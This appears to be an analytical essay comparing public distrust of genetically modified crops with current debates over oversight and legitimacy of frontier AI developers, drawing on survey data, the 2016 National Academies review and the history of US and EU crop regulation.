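# Lessons from public distrust of agricultural biotechnology for legitimate AI oversight

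## What happened with GM crops, and why people compare it with AI

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose DNA scientists have altered by genetic engineering, usually by inserting a gene from another organism. American farmers adopted GM seed quickly after 1996 and now plant it on more than 90% of their maize, soybean and upland cotton land. Most of Europe refused it, although Europeans and Americans had access to much the same science. By 1999, the main British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union (EU) had stopped approving new GM crops.

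The two sides also differed in who checked a crop before sale, who made the final decision, who owned the seed, who could test it, what went on the label, who was held responsible for an accident, and whether anyone asked the public first. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now face a version of each of these questions, and some writers on AI have looked to GM crops for guidance.

### The crops and their two traits

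The US Food and Drug Administration's *Science and History of GMOs and Other Food Modification Processes* explains how scientists make a GM plant. They first look for an organism that has the trait they want. For insect-resistant maize, they found it in *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium that produces a natural insecticide organic farmers had used for years. They copied the gene for the insecticide, inserted the copy into maize DNA, and grew the new plants in greenhouses, then in small field trials and then in larger ones. Insect pests that eat the plant swallow the Bt protein, which kills them by disrupting cells in their guts.

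Herbicide tolerance, the other main trait, lets a crop survive a weedkiller that would otherwise kill it. Farmers can then spray the whole field, usually with glyphosate, and kill only the weeds.

These two traits make up nearly the whole market. According to the US Department of Agriculture's data series *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, herbicide-tolerant seed covered 96% of the country's soybean land, 93% of its upland cotton and about 92% of its maize in 2025. Insect-resistant seed covered 87% of the maize and 91% of the cotton. The figures overlap because most maize and cotton seed now carries both traits.

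Both traits help farmers, but people who eat the crop notice no difference. This mattered in 1999, when Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, turned against GM ingredients. One of its directors told The Independent that customers believed GM products offered no new benefits.

Gene-edited crops are newer. Breeders change the plant's own DNA at chosen points, often leaving no foreign gene in it. EU law calls these methods "new genomic techniques" (NGTs). The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two that the new EU rules cover. One causes mutations without adding DNA from another species, and the other adds DNA only from a plant that could have crossed with the crop naturally.

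### From a tomato to a new European law

The first GM food on general sale was the Flavr Savr tomato, which reached shops on 21 May 1994. Calgene, a small company in Davis, California, had added a reversed copy of one of the tomato's own genes so that the fruit made far less of an enzyme that softens it. Calgene had asked the FDA to rule on the tomato's safety, although BioWorld noted that the law did not require this. According to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018), Calgene sold the tomato with a label, a brochure explaining the engineering and a telephone number for questions. Demand stayed high, but the company knew little about shipping fruit, and *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (2000) attributes the commercial failure to the costs of production and distribution.

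GM seed for the major field crops followed in 1996, and farmers adopted it unusually fast. The area planted with GM crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares that year to 39.9 million in 1999, according to Mohorčich. A GM tomato paste also went on sale in Britain in 1996 and sold well for two years.

British supermarkets began to turn against GM ingredients in March 1998, when Iceland announced that it would remove them from its own-label food by 1 May. The executive responsible recalls the decision in *GM food was "foisted on consumers"*, published by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's made the same promise in March 1999, and Sainsbury's formed a buying group with Carrefour in France, Migros in Switzerland and others to find GM-free supplies, according to *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999), from the farming news service FWi. Tesco and the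 food manufacturer Unilever followed in late April. By then every major British chain favoured GM-free ingredients.

It is less clear how many customers had asked for this. FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999) reported that Tesco acted after a survey in which one in four customers wanted GM products off the shelves. According to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*, Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when the Lords asked how many, the answer was a rather small percentage. The article adds that even fewer customers positively wanted GM food. A worried minority could probably get GM products removed because hardly anyone would miss them.

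Public opinion was also shifting. Mohorčich reproduces results from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, in which opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. In the Netherlands it rose only from 22% to 25%, so opinion varied widely between European countries. In the United States, the share of people who said they would be less likely to buy food from insect-resistant crops rose only from 23% in 1997 to 27% in 1999.

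EU governments also stopped approving new GM crops in the same years. The halt formally ended in 2004, but little GM farming followed. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, is grown in the EU today, and Quemada (2022), in *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, found it only in Spain and Portugal. In the United States, the debate shifted to labelling in the 2010s, and Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016. An EU regulation of June 2026 will treat some gene-edited plants like conventional ones from July 2028, but crops that carry genes from unrelated species will stay under the old law.

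### What the National Academies found in 2016

If GM food had made people ill, the distrust would be easy to explain. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) is the most thorough review of whether it did. It was published by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private non-profit institutions that advise the US government. Its 20-member committee examined almost 900 publications, heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments.

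The committee found no differences suggesting that the GM foods on sale posed a higher health risk than their conventional counterparts. It drew on several kinds of evidence because each had weaknesses. Animal feeding studies often used samples too small to detect a real effect, but the many studies taken together showed no harm. Livestock health records showed no decline after farmers switched to GM feed. No long-term controlled study of people existed, so the committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. Cancer rates had changed in similar ways in both regions. Coeliac disease and autism had risen similarly in Britain and the United States, and the committee also found no link between GM food and obesity, diabetes, kidney disease or food allergies.

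The National Academies committee cautioned that the disease data contain known biases and that any new food may have subtle effects that nobody detects. It also pointed out that reassuring statements from other scientific bodies tend to carry similar caveats, and that science cannot show any food to be absolutely safe.

The environmental findings were more mixed. Farmers sprayed less insecticide on Bt maize and cotton, and their fields tended to hold more kinds of insects than sprayed fields of similar non-Bt varieties. The committee found no conclusive proof that GM crops had caused environmental damage, though it left some questions open, including whether heavy glyphosate use had contributed to the decline of the monarch butterfly. It also found that weeds in many places had evolved resistance to glyphosate. Some insects had become resistant to Bt where growers failed to keep nearby patches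 of ordinary crop in which susceptible insects could survive and breed. The National Academies called evolved resistance a major agricultural problem. Expert bodies also disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as a probable human carcinogen in 2015, and the European Food Safety Authority then judged a cancer risk unlikely.

Most farmers who adopted GM soybean, cotton and maize benefited economically, though results varied widely by place. National statistics did not show American yields rising faster than before.

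The harm that researchers have measured has occurred mainly in fields, and mainly in countries that planted the crops, so it cannot explain why British shoppers and supermarkets rejected GM food in 1998 and 1999. Shoppers who declined a new food that offered them no benefit were contradicting very little evidence, since nobody then had twenty years of disease records to consult. The committee saw no health case for compulsory labels, but held that labelling involves value choices that technical assessment cannot settle.

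### Trust, trustworthiness, acceptance and legitimacy

Writers on GM crops often use "trust" for several different things without distinguishing them. In the strict sense, trust is a willingness to rely on a person or institution whose work one cannot check. Mohorčich quotes a woman from north London who described its absence in 1996: "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." More official reassurance would presumably have made her worry more.

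An institution is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Before the 2016 review came out, the campaign group Food & Water Watch objected that the Academies took money from biotechnology firms and let "pro-GMO scientists" write their reports, according to HealthyWomen's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds*. But the review was sponsored by three charitable funds, the US Department of Agriculture and the National Academy of Sciences, not by any seed company, and outside experts reviewed the text. The sponsor list does not settle the wider complaint about the Academies' other income. An opinion poll could not show whether the Academies deserve trust, because people's trust or distrust may be mistaken.

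People can accept a product, in the sense of buying, using or tolerating it, with little trust in it, as British sales of GM tomato paste show. The cans were conspicuously labelled as GM and sold next to ordinary purée, with explanatory pamphlets available. They also cost nearly a fifth less for the same weight. Shoppers bought more than 1.8 million of them between 1996 and early 1999, and at many locations the GM paste at first outsold the ordinary purée. When the news turned bad, whatever buyers had felt about the product did not last, and sales fell sharply within one autumn.

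*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. (Political philosophers also use the word for power that is in fact rightful, whatever people believe.) The Iceland executive's complaint was partly about legitimacy. He objected that companies had "foisted" GM food on consumers who had no real understanding of the risks. Someone could make that objection even if they thought the food was perfectly safe.

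Abiri's main claim is that good performance does not produce legitimacy. The test case is social media, where platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public still began to ask why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Fairer procedures helped only up to a point. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews content decisions much as a court would. Abiri accepts that such a body can improve how a company uses its power, but it cannot justify the company having that power in the first place.

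Abiri therefore argues that lawmakers should treat legitimacy as a goal of AI regulation in its own right, alongside safety, and proposes three principles. Important rules should come from bodies that people already recognise as entitled to make them, such as legislatures and regulators. People should be able to find the rules and understand the reasons for them. Anyone subject to a decision should be able to challenge it before an impartial reviewer.

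Abiri's argument is mostly conceptual, and one study he cites complicates it. Fu, Xu and Zhang found that legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made even online censorship seem more legitimate to Chinese respondents. If people accept rules as legitimate because they are well presented, their belief is a poor guide to whether a power deserves legitimacy. Abiri recognizes this danger and warns against consultation and paperwork that change nothing in practice.

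### The companies at the frontier of AI

Frontier AI developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Abiri counts them among the private holders of public power because they write the rulebooks and build the safeguards that shape what a model will do for people all over the world, without a mandate from any electorate.

The core of the dispute in late 2026 is how much of that work should stay inside the companies. Governments, developers and critics disagree about who should test a model before release, how much access to give outside evaluators (people or bodies that the developer does not employ), who may stop a release, and who pays when a system causes harm. The public is uneasy about AI. *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on American opinion, cites a Pew Research Center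 poll in which 52% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and a YouGov poll in which more than 70% said AI was developing too fast. In a CNBC poll of people aged 18 to 34, most did not trust the industry's leading figures to act responsibly with the technology. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people trust the makers of AI even less than they trust AI. Some of the anger is about new data centres, and technology companies have had to offer job guarantees and investment in clean water to towns that object to them.

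### Drawing lessons from the history

Earlier writers have drawn lessons from the GM story, usually measuring success by adoption. Quemada wants African publics to accept gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population, and treats Europe's rejection of GM crops as a failure that should not be repeated. Mohorčich takes no side on GM food but still asks what speeds or slows the spread of a product. Adoption is a poor measure for AI oversight, because a public that rejects a dangerous or unaccountable product has judged well. It is more useful to ask how a particular institutional choice affected trust, and whether the institution deserved the trust it gained or lost.

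The answer depends on how well the evidence isolates the effect of that one choice, and comparing America with Europe isolates it poorly. The two differed in their laws, but also in their supermarkets, their ideas of what farming is for and their recent food scares. The National Academies had the same problem with crop yields. Farms that planted Bt seed often harvested more than farms that did not, but the farmers who chose Bt may have had other advantages to begin with. If so, a simple comparison would attribute the effect of those advantages to the seed. Similarly, a country may have passed strict GM laws because its public was already wary, in which case we can learn little from the laws about what made people wary.

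Timing is also unreliable evidence of cause. Sales of the British tomato paste dropped in the autumn of 1998, shortly after a television broadcast in which the scientist Arpad Pusztai suggested that genetic engineering itself might have affected rats fed on GM potatoes. Later analysis found his conclusions wrong. A House of Commons committee report suggests that the broadcast started the slump. That may well be right, but the supermarket Iceland had announced its withdrawal five months earlier, so some movement away from GM food had already begun.

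Better evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a real event, such as one state passing a law that its neighbours do not, lets researchers compare people affected by the change with similar people who were not. The GM record contains few of these, and for several of the choices that matter most, the evidence consists of surveys, sequences of events and participants' recollections.

Even a well-isolated effect of food labeling needs further argument before it can be applied to AI. A label on a can gives shoppers a choice because they can buy a different one. A person whose employer or bank has adopted an AI model may have no alternative, so a label would have to help in some other way.

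## How trust in institutions shaped attitudes to GM food and to AI

Scientists and officials who could not understand the opposition to GM food usually attributed it to ignorance. Psychologists later pointed to moral conviction, and sociologists to people's experience of the companies and regulators in charge. These explanations call for different remedies. Teaching people genetics might help if ignorance is the cause, but it will do little to reassure someone who thinks the regulator is too weak to stand up to the seed companies.

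Distrust of institutions is a better-supported explanation for why people reject GM food than ignorance is. But researchers still disagree about whether distrust causes the rejection or only accompanies it.

### Ignorance

In surveys by Pew Research Center (2015), 88% of scientists from the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the American public. Over a fifth of Britons mistakenly believed that GM tomatoes contain genes but ordinary tomatoes do not, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. Fernbach and colleagues found in 2019 that the strongest opponents of GM food knew the least about the science.

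Across the whole population, however, knowledge predicts opinion poorly. *The “Trust Gap” Hypothesis* (Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen, 2003) compared the 1999 Eurobarometer with a parallel American telephone survey from 2000 and found that knowledge and education were only weakly linked to support for biotechnology. *Misplaced faith* (Priest, 2001) had already found, using another American survey, that trust in the institutions involved predicted support better than knowledge of genetics did. Fernbach's result is compatible with this, because the most extreme opponents may be a small group who differ from everyone else. It also does not show that teaching them genetics would change their minds.

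Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food* (2015) reported sizeable differences in Americans' views of GM food by education and by knowledge of science. But the public also tended to doubt that scientists clearly understood the health effects of GM food. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2016 survey in which only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood these effects very well. People who doubt scientists' understanding have little reason to change their minds on hearing that 88% of scientists think GM food is safe.

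The 37% figure may not mean much either. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people form views about risk, argues that American surveys on the risks of GM food are not valid, because ordinary Americans have no opinion about GM food and eat it in huge quantities. Respondents may form a view only when an interviewer asks whether they fear it. On this account, Americans accepted GM food without trusting or distrusting anyone in particular.

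### Moral objections and missing benefits

Scott, Inbar and Rozin argued in 2016 that many American opponents of GM food object on moral grounds and would keep objecting whatever the risks and benefits. If that is right, neither safety data nor a better regulator would win these opponents over.

European opinion looks more conditional. *Biotechnology and the European public*, an analysis of the November 1999 Eurobarometer survey, found widespread opposition to GM food but continued support for medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. People refused the risks when they saw real moral difficulties, no real benefit, or both. Someone who objected absolutely to altering genes would presumably have rejected the medical uses too, although a person could object absolutely to altering genes in food alone.

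Moral views can also change. In a 2003 survey of 994 Italians, 52% thought it morally unacceptable to put human genes into animals to grow organs for transplant, or to transfer genes into plants to make them more resistant. *Consumer Awareness and Acceptance of Biotechnological Solutions for Gluten-Free Products* reports a 2020 survey in which Italians' opinions on the usefulness and moral acceptability of food biotechnology had shifted, though they saw as much risk in it as before. The comparison is loose because the later study was mainly about products for people who avoid gluten. Still, the shift is hard to reconcile with the idea that most objectors hold a fixed moral rule.

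A product's purpose often seems to matter more to people than the method used to make it. In 2020 the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board surveyed 2,016 people about gene editing, and *Sustainable use of CRISPR/Cas in fish aquaculture* reports that their attitudes depended heavily on what breeders would use it for. About two-thirds were positive about using it to cut pesticide use and prevent crop losses, or to adapt crops to a changing climate, according to *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*. Those answers concern gene-edited crops, so they may overstate support for GM crops that carry genes from unrelated species.

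In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), George Gaskell and colleagues challenge the common view that people oppose GM food because they misjudge its risks, and that accurate information from trusted sources would therefore reduce their opposition. The first GM crops offered shoppers almost no benefit, as Tesco's customers noticed, so a person could correctly judge the risk to be very small and still see no reason to take it.

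### The questions people asked in five countries

The most detailed evidence on why Europeans distrusted GM food comes from group discussions. Marris, Wynne and colleagues ran 55 of them for PABE, a project funded by the European Commission, and reported the results in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). They held 11 in each of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between September 1998 and October 1999, and deliberately recruited groups they expected to disagree. They also interviewed people on all sides of the GM dispute about what they thought the public believed.

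The participants knew little about genetic engineering or how governments regulated it, but they mostly did not base their concerns on false beliefs, and learning more genetics would not have answered their questions. They wanted to know why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit and who had decided to develop them. They asked whether regulators had the power and money to stand up to large companies. They also asked what would happen if the crops caused unexpected harm, who would be responsible and how anyone would hold them to account.

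People drew on what they already knew to judge the likely answers. Some of this knowledge was about nature, such as that bees fly from field to field. Some came from working life, where they had seen that people do not fully follow even well-meant rules. Most often they relied on the past behavior of companies and regulators, and they could give many examples of mismanagement.

Marris and colleagues found that most people were ambivalent about GM crops. They approved of some promised benefits, such as lower pesticide use, but doubted they would ever see them. They saw the industry's claim that GM crops could feed the world as a marketing ploy. They were more favourable to medical uses of genetic modification, partly because they thought testing, regulation and public information were better in medicine.

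The participants assumed that scientists could not predict every effect of a new technology. They did not demand proof that GM food carried no risk, but they were disturbed when officials denied that any uncertainty existed. This may explain why the north London woman began to worry when someone told her not to. If you already believe that some uncertainty is unavoidable, an official who claims there is none gives you a reason to doubt everything else he tells you.

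The group discussions are good evidence about the reasons people give for their views. Participants gave broadly the same reasons in all five countries and throughout the period, even as the public debate in Britain and France grew much more intense. Group discussions cannot show how many people in a country hold a view, and what people say in a discussion may differ from what they do in a shop.

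That similarity makes it harder to attribute Europe's refusal of GM crops to distrust. Spaniards raised much the same doubts as Britons, yet Spanish farmers grow GM maize. Something else must explain why similar doubts led to different results, perhaps the campaigners, supermarkets or governments in each country.

### Mad cow disease

The scandal people mention most often in this history is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 1996 the British health secretary announced that BSE might be linked to a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which kills people. He added that the risk from eating beef was now probably extremely small. Quemada argues that people lost trust because the government had been slow to respond and communicated badly. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in the same year as the announcement.

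It followed an earlier failure, in which hospitals in many countries gave patients blood contaminated with HIV during the 1980s and 1990s. Courts in western Europe and Japan convicted several officials. By the end of the 1990s, according to Issues in Science and Technology, Britons were likely to trust only science they saw as independent. They trusted Greenpeace more than their government, which they considered secretive and often misleading.

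BSE alone cannot explain why people rejected GM food. British shoppers bought plenty of GM tomato paste in the two years after the health secretary's announcement. Opposition to GM food also grew far more in Greece than in the Netherlands, and a scandal centred on Britain does not easily explain that difference. The contaminated blood explains the rejection no better, because Quemada's list of affected countries includes the United States and Canada, where people went on to eat GM food without much protest.

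Participants in the PABE discussion groups described BSE as typical of how the institutions involved behave, whereas officials and companies often told the researchers that it had destroyed existing trust. Participants also thought that policymakers had learned nothing from BSE and expected them to handle GM crops in the same way. If people believed this, a government could not restore trust by showing that it had dealt with BSE.

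Marris and colleagues concluded that, to regain trust, institutions would have to behave well for a long time and in many fields besides GM crops. They advised institutions to admit past errors, say openly what they do not know, explain how they weighed competing interests, and punish mismanagement heavily. The advice is sensible, but the researchers inferred it from people's complaints and did not test whether following it restores trust. Research on nuclear energy gives some reason for pessimism. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) describes Paul Slovic's 1993 finding that bad events affect reported trust much more than good events do.

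### America, Europe and the trust gap

*Worlds apart* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) examined why Americans seemed untroubled by a technology that was causing Europeans so many difficulties. Surveys show that Americans and Europeans ranked institutions in a similar order of trust, so trust in different institutions does not seem to explain the contrast. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that Europeans trusted doctors, university scientists and consumer organisations most, and national governments and the biotechnology industry least. Americans also put scientists and doctors at the top and the food industry near the bottom.

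Priest and colleagues therefore looked at the trust gap, the difference between a person's trust in one group and their trust in another. Two people may both have moderate trust in the seed industry, but if one of them trusts environmental groups much more than the industry, she has a reason to believe those groups when they contradict it. Priest and colleagues concluded that differences in these gaps explained the transatlantic divide better than differences in knowledge or education. But their surveys date from 1999 and 2000, after European supermarkets had begun to drop GM ingredients, so the dispute itself could have widened the gaps.

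### Does trust come before acceptance?

Many surveys find that people who trust the authorities are more willing to accept GM food. The usual explanation is that shoppers cannot test the food themselves, so they rely on a regulator or a company. If they trust it, they believe its assurances, see less risk in the food and perhaps more benefit, and so accept it. *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* summarises a Swiss telephone survey of 693 people that fits this explanation, in which trust affected acceptance indirectly. It also lists a 2001 American survey of 342 people, in which those who trusted the government were more likely to accept GM food.

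People's attitudes to GM food could also shape their trust in regulators, rather than the reverse. A woman who already dislikes the idea of GM food might tell an interviewer that it is risky, that it has no benefits, and that she doesn't trust the people who regulate it, all because of that general dislike. If many people answered this way, a survey would show a strong link between trust and acceptance even though their views of the regulator had no influence on their views of the food.

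Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared these two accounts using three sets of survey data from the British public. They also measured affect, a person's general good or bad feeling about something. If affect lies behind all the answers, it should account for much of the connection between them. They found that it explained a large part of the links between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust in regulation and acceptance. They concluded that trust expresses how acceptable people find GM food rather than determining it.

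Similarly, James (2006) reviewed earlier research and noted that surveys had found a weak positive effect of trust on support for biotechnology, while experiments had found little or no effect. Experiments are better evidence of an effect because the researcher can change one factor and observe the result.

In Europe, trust in national governments and the biotechnology industry rose noticeably between 2005 and 2010, and trust in the industry rose most. Yet most Europeans did not support GM food in 2002, and *Sustainable use of CRISPR/Cas in fish aquaculture* reports that this had not changed by 2010. This comparison is evidence against the idea that trust produces acceptance, but it is weak evidence on its own because many other things happened in those years.

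These results weaken the claim that improving institutions leads people to accept a technology. A food agency could publish its data, remove conflicts of interest and earn a better reputation, and people might still not want GM food. A low trust score is also weak evidence that a regulator has done badly, because some respondents may be judging the product rather than the regulator.

The conduct of institutions may still matter despite Poortinga and Pidgeon's result. A general dislike of GM food must have causes, and the PABE participants traced much of their unease to decades of watching companies and regulators. If bad conduct shapes people's feelings slowly and over many issues, a survey taken at one moment would miss the effect. A regulator that catches mistakes is also worth having even if it doesn't lead anyone to buy more GM food.

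### European opinion since 1999

Europeans seem to have become less worried about GM food over the past two decades, but the size of the change is uncertain. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that 86% had a reluctant attitude in 1999, 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. For 2019, however, *Sustainable use of CRISPR/Cas in fish aquaculture* reports that only 27% of respondents expressed concern about GM ingredients in food or drink.

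The two figures for 2019 must come from different questions. Someone can prefer to avoid GM food without counting it among their concerns, especially if they rarely see it on sale. The 27% may therefore reflect how rarely Europeans encounter GM food as much as any growth in trust. It is not comparable with the older figures and does not show that opposition collapsed.

### What surveys show about AI

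In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. Each person rated their confidence in five potential developers of AI, chosen at random from a list of 15 organisations and groups. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in technology companies, while Facebook came last. Asked separately about managing AI in the public's best interests, 41% had confidence in technology companies but only 26% in the federal government.

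As with GM food, people trusted academic scientists more than companies and elected government. But a person's confidence in the various organisations did not predict whether they supported developing AI. Zhang and Dafoe point out that this differs from earlier findings on other new technologies. Perhaps few people in 2018 connected AI with any particular institution, in which case the result might be different now.

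More recent research suggests that trust in government and trust in companies have opposite effects on support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a nationally representative US survey. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulation, including slowing AI development or banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less likely to support restrictions. A trusted regulator might therefore lead people to demand tighter limits on AI rather than make AI more popular.

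Most of the polls from 2026 are about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of US adults between 17 and 23 February, in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. The AP-NORC poll had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so the two polls show no clear change over those seven months.

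Most Democrats and most Republicans share this worry. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. A YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June found a smaller gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly.

Americans want the government to act on AI but doubt that it will handle it well. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. But when the pollsters asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023.

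Young people have become angrier about AI. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites a Gallup survey of Generation Z, published in March, in which the share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), Gallup also found that only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

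Americans are using AI more even as their opinion of it worsens, whereas sales of GM tomato paste fell soon after news coverage turned negative. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults were using chatbots every day by early 2026, but that more people expected AI to affect them badly than well. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported rising use, worsening opinions and low trust.

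### Whether the pattern matches

In figures from Stanford University's AI Index, reported in The New Republic, 73% of experts were positive about AI's long-term effect on jobs, against 23% of the public. This 50-point gap is almost the same as the 51-point gap over the safety of GM food, but ignorance is an even weaker explanation for it, because scientists can study whether a food on sale is safe to eat, while the effect of AI on jobs is still a forecast. People may also reasonably doubt that those who build a technology will share in the harm it causes.

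Critics of AI are also asking much the same questions as the PABE participants, who asked who would benefit from GM crops and who had decided to develop them. The New Republic quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who describes a growing view of AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". These attitudes are closer to European attitudes to GM food in the late 1990s than to American ones, because most Americans ate GM food without giving it much thought and few could now say the same about AI.

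This does not make Americans more distrustful than Europeans. They do seem gloomier about AI than the world as a whole. Axios cites Stanford data in which 59% of respondents worldwide expected AI to do more good than harm in 2025, up from 55% the year before. But a global average is weak evidence about Europe. When Zhang and Dafoe compared their own survey with the EU's from 2017, similar shares of both publics agreed that AI and robots need careful management (82% in the United States). Americans have become more worried since then, and Europeans may have too. Only a new survey that asks both publics the same questions could show which now trusts companies and regulators less.

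## Who checks safety before release

Suppose a company wants to sell maize it has engineered to survive glyphosate in the United States and the European Union. In both places, the company would run the safety tests itself and officials would read its results. The biggest difference is that EU law forbids the sale until a public authority approves it, while American law lets the company decide for itself that the maize is safe to eat. Europeans were still no calmer than Americans about such crops, which suggests that strict review isn't enough to earn trust.

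### The American route

The US government set out its system in 1986 in the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which created no new regulator. The framework relied on existing laws and divided the work among the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026).

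The company would deal with the USDA first, because it has to grow the maize outdoors long before it has anything to sell. The USDA's power over GM crops comes from laws against plant pests, which are organisms that injure or sicken plants. Maize is not a plant pest, but genetic engineers often use a bacterium that causes plant disease to carry a new gene into a plant's cells. Under rules from 1987, this is enough for the USDA to treat the maize as a possible pest until the company shows otherwise. If the company had shot the gene into the cells on tiny metal particles and used no DNA from a plant pest, these rules might not have applied to the same maize.

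For a field trial, the company needs either a permit or a notification, which is a quicker procedure with conditions fixed in advance. When it has enough data, it petitions the USDA to stop regulating the maize. It has to show that the plant is no more likely to act as a pest than ordinary maize. If the USDA agrees, its authority over the crop ends. APHIS, the USDA branch that handles these petitions, has announced that it will no longer analyse a crop's environmental effects when it reviews a petition, because it has no power to act on what it finds. It will still publish its draft reviews for public comment.

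So the USDA's review does not cover the spread of glyphosate-resistant weeds, because a maize plant can encourage heavy spraying without being a pest.

According to FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information*, the EPA registers pesticides, including those that a crop makes for itself. The EPA would therefore review the insecticide in a Bt maize. The glyphosate-tolerant maize discussed here makes no pesticide, so the EPA would review only the glyphosate that farmers spray on it and set a limit on how much may remain in food.

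The FDA's part is voluntary for the company, and the agency's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* describes the steps. The company can meet FDA staff early on to ask what data they would want. It then completes its own safety assessment and sends in a summary. FDA staff look for unresolved questions, such as whether the food contains a new toxin or allergen, or differs in nutrition from its traditionally bred counterpart. Once they are satisfied, they send the company a letter saying the agency has no questions about the assessment. The letter is not an approval, and in it the FDA reminds the company that it remains legally responsible for the food's safety. ASTA (2026), the American seed industry's trade association, notes that the FDA is not expected to review the submission exhaustively.

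The comparison with a traditional counterpart follows a principle called substantial equivalence, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published in 1993 and European assessors also use. If a new food closely matches one that people have long eaten safely, regulators can treat it as equally safe and focus on the differences. The maize company would grow its plants beside ordinary maize, measure the nutrients and known toxins in both, and test the added protein separately.

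Regulators need a shortcut like this because whole foods are hard to test. Toxicologists can give a rat a hundred times the human dose of a chemical additive, but a rat can eat only so much maize before the unbalanced diet itself makes it ill. But a comparison can only find differences in the substances someone chose to measure, and regulators still have to judge how large a difference has to be before it matters.

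### Monsanto asks for rules, then for fewer

Monsanto, the leading company in GM crops, had lobbied for federal regulation. *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), a New York Times investigation based on company records and interviews, describes how four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for regulation. The company had no GM products to sell yet, but its executives thought that government rules would reassure a nervous public and that consumers might otherwise reject its products. The Reagan administration was deregulating other industries at the time, and the head of the EPA doubted that his agency should regulate field tests at all. Monsanto overcame his doubts by raising the prospect of hearings in Congress.

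A strategy paper Monsanto drafted that October also proposed making consumer and environmental groups regular advisers. Earle Harbison, then the company's president, expected winning people over to take at least a decade.

New managers dropped this plan in the early 1990s. They believed science had already answered the safety worries, and they wanted to reach the market quickly. In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced the policy the industry now preferred, under which GM products would get the same oversight as others "instead of being hampered by unnecessary regulation".

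The policy depended on an exemption in food law. A company needs FDA approval to put a new additive in food, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe (GRAS). The FDA announced that it would presume GM foods to be GRAS, but it could still demand a formal petition if a particular food raised safety questions. Calgene's Flavr Savr tomato contained an enzyme that makes cells resistant to certain antibiotics, and the company went through the petition procedure for that enzyme. For most GM foods, the FDA only recommended that companies consult it.

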